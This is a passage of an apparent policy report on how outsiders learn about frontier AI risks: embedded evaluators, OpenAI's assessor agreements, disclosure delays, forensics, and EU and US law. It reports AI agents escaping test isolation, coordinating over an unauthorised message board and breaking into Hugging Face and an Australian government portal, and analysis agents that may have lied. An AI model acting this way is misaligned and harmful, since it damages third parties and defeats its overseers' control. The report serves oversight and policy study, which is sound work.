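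The agents doing the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysis agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Their overall counts are probably more reliable than their individual accounts, some of which they couldn't check against the full transcript.

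Readers of the public report see less evidence than OpenAI does. The private version included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed at most thirty in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. Outsiders can judge whether an agent was joking, planning or confused only where they can read its original words.

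OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the report except the agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The published report states that, apart from the redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. That statement helps readers much more than the summary of the monitoring review does. The investigators also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions on the seven questions.

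### Two pledges and a proposal

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact information that was legally privileged, commercially sensitive, security-sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

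Both promises left the details open. An employee's access depends on the job, and "commercially sensitive" could cover much of what evaluators would want to publish. Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that companies should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for a weakness that someone could exploit, but without a deadline, a slow repair could delay publication indefinitely.

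In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment to assess how badly a developer's AI agents might plausibly behave. Ideally, evaluators would be able to use the same code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

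On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire specialises in *interpretability*, the study of how models work internally. Several of the terms below come from the announcements quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Length | Access | Publication |
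|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, including of supporting evidence |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward); a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | – | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | – |
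| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and approved researchers | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internals | – | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

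If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will spend roughly 500 working days on the assessment, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face inquiry. They will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo's access also covers code, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI (Infobae, *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*, 2026).

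METR has a narrow subject, but it can set its own priorities, run its own experiments and change direction as it learns more. This freedom suits a search for unknown faults better than seven questions fixed in advance. But if a suspicion leads to another training run, METR can't investigate it there. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal.

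Transluce will check the tests on which OpenAI bases its claims about alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking among the behaviours those tests should capture. The two organisations plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

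Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than independent assessment, since its main audience is the company it is assessing. It also has commercial interests in the industry. The Information reported that OpenAI had explored buying it for more than $5 billion and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought it would be worth more as an independent company selling its technology to several developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has endorsed embedded assessments, wants evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. Goodfire's tools might still reveal faults that the others miss, but readers have less reason to treat its findings as independent.

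### How the terms compare with employee-like access

OpenAI said assessors would receive some of the same internal resources its researchers use, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

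OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold information simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo would have trouble enforcing this, since it can't see what OpenAI has withheld and most documents about training a frontier model contain some intellectual property. An assessor can at least publish a list of the questions it couldn't answer, which Apollo says it will do.

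In OpenAI's defence, there are no agreed standards for embedded assessments yet. The company said it had developed its procedures with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It expected to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when making this link.

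The short duration is easier to defend than the limits on staff contact. Charnock and colleagues accept temporary reviews when evaluators are testing a new kind of assessment, and no outsiders are known to have examined a frontier training run from the inside before. But a six-week visit could include Slack access as easily as a permanent one. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, although checking this was one of the main purposes of the original pledges. Transluce's planned review of release decisions would cover only part of that question.

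### What employees can tell an assessor

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

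Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in May. If the logs Apollo can read have a matching gap, Apollo can report the failure, subject to redactions. If Apollo can't see those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, readers would learn that the company wouldn't attest to something, but not necessarily what the engineer said. If the engineer isn't on the approved list, OpenAI finds out about the conversation before Apollo hears the details.

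The attestation rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it confirms. The restriction on who may talk is harder to justify. Embedded evaluators are useful partly because employees may tell them about problems they haven't raised with management, and those employees are unlikely to want the company informed first. Charnock and colleagues recommend that agreements preserve employees' and evaluators' existing rights to report wrongdoing, but those rights may not cover an engineer who only suspects that a test was badly designed.

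OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers adds to this worry. All three were closely involved with the inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi's summary, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't take a position on whether the dismissals were justified, but he expects them to discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

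After the November announcement, all three criticised the terms, arguing that they make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in their access to safety information. He asked his colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

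## What people without access learned, and when

In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal run by the Australian government. Nobody in that government knew about the break-in for the next 83 days, so unlike the auditors who negotiated with OpenAI, officials didn't know what to ask for.

### Not knowing, and knowing but being refused

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a law review article about government secrets, calls a secret *shallow* if people know that something is being kept from them and *deep* if they don't. Pozen took the terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who wrote about secrets between private parties. Suppose a manager holds a closed-door meeting about an employee's performance. The employee can ask what was said only if they know about the meeting.

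Most tools for forcing disclosure work only on shallow secrets, meaning those that outsiders know exist. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a requester must describe records well enough for an agency to find them. Someone bringing a lawsuit needs to know roughly what to complain about, and legislators can't restrict a programme they have never heard of. If a government refuses a request, the requester can appeal, sue or campaign for a new law.

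Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree. It depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and how early they find out. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. If a few Justice Department lawyers hear of the plot, the secret becomes shallower even though the public still knows nothing, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law and they may object.

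How deep a secret is also depends on how broadly we describe it. Americans in the Second World War knew their government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have expected an atomic bomb.

A shallow secret is enough to let officials speak frankly, which is a reason they often give for secrecy. The public knows, for example, that US Supreme Court justices discuss cases in private. Deep secrecy can still be useful. A health agency that has just discovered a new virus might avoid a panic by saying nothing until it knows how the virus spreads. Pozen objects that the agency would then be deciding alone whether avoiding panic matters more than letting people take precautions.

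Shallow secrets can also do harm. Condon later argued in the *Washington University Law Review* that legal scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct.

### How far the distinction applies to AI companies

The practical difference between deep and shallow secrets and the point about how broadly to describe a secret also apply to companies. The public knows that AI companies run unreleased models, but nobody in Australia could have worked out from this that one of those models had got into a government server.

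It also matters which people inside a company know. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal package server (a store of software for them to install) as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. In early July, leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how significant the agents' messages were. Someone whose job was to study misaligned models might have reacted differently, as Pozen's lawyers might have.

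Pozen's democratic argument doesn't apply as well to private companies. Citizens can demand information from a government because it acts in their name and spends their taxes. A private company has no such relationship with the public, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover it. People who know about an unreleased model may have fewer ways to challenge a company's refusal to disclose information than a government's. People whom the model has harmed or endangered have the strongest claim to the information, because they need it to protect themselves. Their situation is closer to Scheppele's original setting than to Pozen's.

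Scheppele also defined a secret as something one party intentionally conceals. An AI company may leave everyone uninformed without concealing anything, because it doesn't know what its own agents have done. Disclosure rules can't help until the company finds the problem, since it has nothing to disclose before then.

### Why internal use leaves outsiders uninformed

When a company sells access to a model, people can learn about problems from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors, whether or not the company cooperates. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that when only employees use a model, these sources are missing and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to release.

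Outsiders may have no launch to notice, because a model can gradually change from an experiment into an everyday tool as staff give it more tasks and permissions. Teams can also train separate versions for different purposes, so someone who learned about the original model in January might know little about the versions in use by March.

A regulator with the power to demand documents, like someone filing a freedom of information request, has to know what to ask for, in this case which company and which model. Incident reports reveal failures but not the normal operation that preceded them. Whistleblowers have to recognise that something is wrong and risk their careers to report it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts these methods with nuclear power, where US regulators keep inspectors on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial plans and results before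 and during testing.

The incidents of 2026 are a partial exception to the claim that internal systems give off no signals, because an organisation may notice when an agent breaks into its computers. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion and told the public about it before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible, but Hugging Face could not say whose agents had carried it out. The Australian agency learned of its breach from OpenAI.

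In both of OpenAI's incidents, the agents were taking tests rather than doing the company's work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* uses "internal deployment" for systems already operating inside a company, not those still in development. A rule limited to internal deployment in this sense might therefore miss both incidents.

### Four incidents and their dates

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew |
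|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Intrusion: by 16 July; OpenAI's role: 20 July | Intrusion: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email arrived 10 September; staff read it 11 September | Late September |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July |
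| Google model enters companies' systems during a test | May | – | – | September |

The Medicare dates are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

**Hugging Face.** Nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face the same day. It had seen warning signs before the attack. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access to the package server. OpenAI took that server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. None of the warnings pointed to that attack, but OpenAI acknowledges that some could have led it to respond sooner.

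On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies compared evidence and established the link within a day.

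**Medicare.** The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then found a way into a portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. During the 83-day delay, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days, then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. A duty to notify victims could have shortened only the second period, since shortening the first would have required OpenAI to notice the breach sooner.

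Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* appears to mix time zones in its 84-day count, since the breach happened on 18 June US time and the email arrived on 10 September Australian time.

OpenAI attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable in a review of that size, because false alarms would waste the time of many organisations. But OpenAI said in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password, so other people might have been able to do the same. A provisional warning in August would have let the agency start checking its server while OpenAI confirmed the details.

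OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which also received hoaxes. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and OpenAI's choice of inbox.

The public found out when Albanese announced the breach in late September. His government had also kept it secret, and its staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. The announcement allowed Senator Fatima Payman to request the government's correspondence, which the responsible minister released on 23 November. In August she had no reason to think there was anything to request. Her request produced the government's records but not OpenAI's.

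Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach 91 to 120 days after it happened. Google confirmed in September that one of its models had entered real companies' systems in May, 93 to 152 days earlier. Both delays are measured from the breach to public disclosure, so they may include time before the developer knew of the breach as well as time when it knew but hadn't disclosed it.

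The Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life) describes Google's incident as the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems by itself. That description may already be out of date, since Anthropic's breaches go back to April. Any such claim can change when someone discloses an older incident.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

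We can't estimate a typical delay from these four incidents, because we know only about incidents that have come to light. Suppose ten similar breaches happened in June, and the public learned of five after two months and the other five after a year. Someone counting in November would find only the first five and calculate an average delay of two months, when the average for all ten is seven months.

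Other biases may work in the opposite direction. A company that quickly and privately warns a victim about a minor breach may never announce it, while a long delay affecting a government makes news around the world. These cases show that delays of several months happen, but they don't show how often.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty without publishing the details of each case. Pozen recommends *second-order disclosure*, in which a government reveals the types of things it keeps secret and the rules for doing so, but not the secrets themselves. One of his examples is Sweden, where agencies list their documents in an official register but can still refuse to release individual ones.

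On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports. Cases that affect other organisations go on what it calls a "Slow Track". Readers learned that these cases might take longer to appear, but not whether any were waiting. The Medicare breach didn't appear to be among the six reports, although OpenAI had emailed the Australian government six days earlier. If OpenAI had also published the number of cases on the Slow Track and the date it discovered each one, outsiders could have asked about them without learning which organisations were still vulnerable.

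There are good reasons to delay a public announcement while a victim fixes a weakness, but they don't justify waiting to tell the victim, who needs the information to fix it.

### Testing a system without permission

Some outsiders know a system well and use it every day but aren't allowed to test it the way they want. Terms of service often prohibit trying to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. A company's automatic monitoring may also wrongly flag the researcher as an attacker and suspend the account. OpenAI exempted the UK AI Security Institute's testers from such bans, but an independent researcher has no exemption by default and may worry about being sued.

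*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two commitments to good-faith researchers. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it protects their accounts from suspension. The paper called for either independent organisations to help decide who qualifies or a transparent appeals process for suspended researchers. Otherwise, a company could protect only the researchers it expected to be friendly.

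A researcher who finds a problem also needs somewhere to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard reports for AI flaws, company programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and shared infrastructure to pass a report to everyone affected. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another company's model.

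Companies have since tended to adopt narrower programmes. In 2025, OpenAI offered a reward for defeating the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, but it vetted participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A programme like this lets researchers attempt things that might otherwise get them banned, but the company still chooses who takes part and what the public hears about the results.

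The Medicare breach also shows why the route a report takes matters. Like an outside researcher, OpenAI had found a flaw in someone else's system. It sent its report through a channel meant for such reports, but nobody read the message for a day and a half. A lone researcher would also not have had OpenAI's name to help persuade staff that the report wasn't a hoax.

None of these protections would help anyone test a model they don't know exists, or one that only employees can use.

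### What investigators can reconstruct afterwards

Once people know about an incident, what they can find out depends on the evidence they can reach. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies the usual access terms to investigations. Unlike Casper and colleagues, it defines grey-box access as having the records of how a system was used but not the model's weights or training data.

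Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial firm uses another company's AI assistant, which starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate:

| | Model's developer (white-box) | Financial firm (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence they can collect | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Logs, prompts, customer history, the assistant's document store, and records of its actions and policy checks | Reported outputs, plus whatever the firm provides |
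| Evidence they can preserve | Signed copies of the weights and data | Dated copies of the document store and logs | Transcripts and the reported version number |
| What they conclude | Someone had poisoned the fine-tuning data | The document store alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | The assistant behaved harmfully, but the cause is unclear |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

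By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model. The regulator can't learn for certain how the old version behaved by prompting the new one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, dated record of which model and settings produced a particular output. The signed records in Schnabl and colleagues' enclave provide part of this evidence, but someone has to set them up before the incident.

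Investigators also have to decide what to save first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. Data in the processor's memory comes first because the next request may overwrite it. The exact text given to the model is also lost unless somebody logs it. Weights and training data last much longer and often explain the most, but they usually stay with the developer, so the people first affected by an incident are often the least able to reach them.

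Nobody has yet tested this proposed framework on a set of real investigations, and its confidence ratings come from an invented case with a known cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that in large models, even white-box methods, such as tracing a behaviour to particular training examples, give clues rather than proof.

The framework also fits a company's customers better than it fits third parties. The financial firm knows which assistant it uses and has the assistant's logs. An organisation attacked by someone else's agent may have only its own server records, and may not know which model was involved, or even that the intruder was a model. It has less information than the black-box regulator, who at least knows which system to query.

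Developers can lose evidence as well. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had records of the June run. If it had deleted them after 30 days, its review would have missed the breach, which might have remained unknown. Services Australia also depended on old records. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file, but the agency could not check that account against any server logs it had already overwritten.

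## What laws, codes and standards entitle each party to see

Services Australia had to rely largely on OpenAI's account of what the company's agent had done on the Medicare portal. Some laws let an authority demand more. How much more depends on who holds the right, what it covers, what must happen before it can be used, and who may be told the results.

### The EU's power to demand documents and models

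The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It regulates *general-purpose AI models*, such as those behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on the most capable, which it calls models with *systemic risk*. The European Commission says companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The company in the invented case would have to report its unreleased model if it were advanced enough, but the notice needn't describe what staff do with the model.

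Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request the documentation developers must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The Commission must state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel that advises the Commission can ask it to make a request.

If the documents aren't enough, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It may bring in independent experts and request access through an API or by other means, "including source code".

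The Commission specified those other means in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The Commission may ask for a model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, permission to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the company's employees have. Evaluators with this access could repeat Anthropic's experiment of suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. No outside evaluator has reported being allowed to do this.

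The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the company from learning the questions and preparing for them. But the same logs would help establish who was responsible if the weights leaked during an evaluation.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

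The powers still leave gaps. The regulation's chapter on evaluations describes technical access in detail but doesn't mention interviews with staff, which evaluators inside companies have found useful for making sense of logs. The public also isn't entitled to the results. The appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can't publish business secrets from the documents it collects for formal proceedings.

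### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data.

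It isn't clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, and under Article 91 developers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. But according to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that elsewhere in the Act, companies may ignore a "simple" request, although the Commission can fine them for an incorrect or misleading answer.

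In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 6 November it sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

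A power to demand documents helps with cases a company has found but not reported, and much less with cases it hasn't found. An Article 92 evaluation could help find those if the evaluators were allowed to search the company's logs. The Commission has not publicly reported using its power to conduct these evaluations, and says it prefers to start with technical discussions with companies.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act applies. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that it could apply if a model escapes a test and affects the EU market. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views, because the agents were in a test that should have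 been isolated but reached a real company's servers.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds the Act somewhat clearer on ordinary internal use, since it covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The exemption for scientific research applies only to systems built and used solely for that purpose. But the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market, and the developer decides which later changes are large enough to require a new assessment. A company that uses a model only internally might therefore owe the Commission little beyond its general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

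Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Its sources thought the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and that it was assessing the replies.

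### What "appropriate" access means in the Code of Practice

Most developers of the largest models have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

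Under this duty, the signatory chooses the evaluator, so no particular evaluator has a right to be chosen. The signatory also negotiates the terms, but access must be "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues proposed access levels AL1 to AL3 to make that word more precise, but the AI Office hasn't adopted them.

The Code is more specific about models already on the market. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought, and a version with fewer safety measures. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test the model and publish their findings responsibly. Unlike Longpre and colleagues' proposed safe harbour, this promise covers only evaluators the company has accepted.

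The AI Office has begun to consider evaluators who work inside companies. In November 2026 it published a *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, asking which internal models, training data and logs such evaluators should see, on what grounds a company might redact or delay a report, and how a report should mark what is missing. OpenAI had already answered some of these questions in its own way in its agreements with Apollo and the others. If the workshop's conclusions influence what counts as "appropriate" access, signatories may find it harder to defend narrower terms.

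### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The comparison below comes mostly from *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which examined both laws as they stood in January 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
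| Summaries of risks from internal use | Quarterly | Quarterly |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Independent check on what companies report | No | No |

Neither law lets the state examine a model. The regulator in the invented case would receive a summary of the risks the company thought its internal use posed, without the test results or logs behind it. New York's register would show that the company is a developer, but not which models it has.

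Under SB 53, a developer reports a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
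- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit the first three, because nobody reported any deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. The fourth comes closest, since agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated communicated on an unauthorised message board and broke out of their test. But using a forbidden channel isn't necessarily deception, and a break-in with limited damage doesn't clearly show that a catastrophe has become more likely. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets the definition, and if it decides that one doesn't, the state may never hear of it. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have reported this one, but at first it didn't know whose agents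 had attacked it.

A definition based on what a model did, such as entering a computer system without permission, would have covered both the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. It would also produce more reports of minor incidents, and an agency would need staff to read them.

SB 53 gives the state another source of information by protecting whistleblowers. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. That list doesn't include outside assessors such as Apollo, so an engineer who tells Apollo's staff that a monitor was switched off for a week would need legal protection from another source. A colleague in another department who reports the same thing to the attorney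 general might also need it.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish a safety framework that explains how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments. Since each developer writes its own framework, a company with an undemanding one might pass easily. Still, a developer that refuses to let any auditor in can't complete the required audit.

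In the 2025–26 session, California legislators proposed rules for AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and let people report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given the developers of certified systems a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have given developers a financial reason to cooperate with a certifier, but also to look for a lenient one.

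### The federal bill and the White House Accord

In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, its lead sponsor, the bill would require transparency and independent assessments from a small number of companies, selected partly by how much they spend on AI research. The last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July.

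The bill would also let the government order restrictions on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors, the company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. Officials would need to know about a dangerous model before an incident to use this power in time, so its effectiveness would depend heavily on what the independent assessors could see and whether they could warn the government.

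The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI, so states would have less freedom to experiment. With a single national rule, companies wouldn't have to meet several different audit requirements. But if the federal assessments turned out to be shallow, a state couldn't add a stricter one.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would let federal regulators request code, training data and weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that the Act's penalties would apply only when a company releases a system, so a company could keep a model in-house indefinitely without facing them.

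The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and gives outsiders no enforceable rights. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. If a company refused to give an auditor a log, the auditor could complain to the board committee or resign, but couldn't use the accord to compel the company to provide it.

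### Four levels of assurance

Laws and contracts that call for an audit also need to specify how thorough it should be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusion. That confidence depends on what the auditor received, which Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe, and on how much the auditor had to take the company's word.

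**AAL-1** is the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to belong here, since its conclusion rested partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

**AAL-2** requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. An auditor might test a model and also examine how staff use it and who decides on its release. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 contain parts of it, but they split the work between assessors with separate and mostly narrow tasks.

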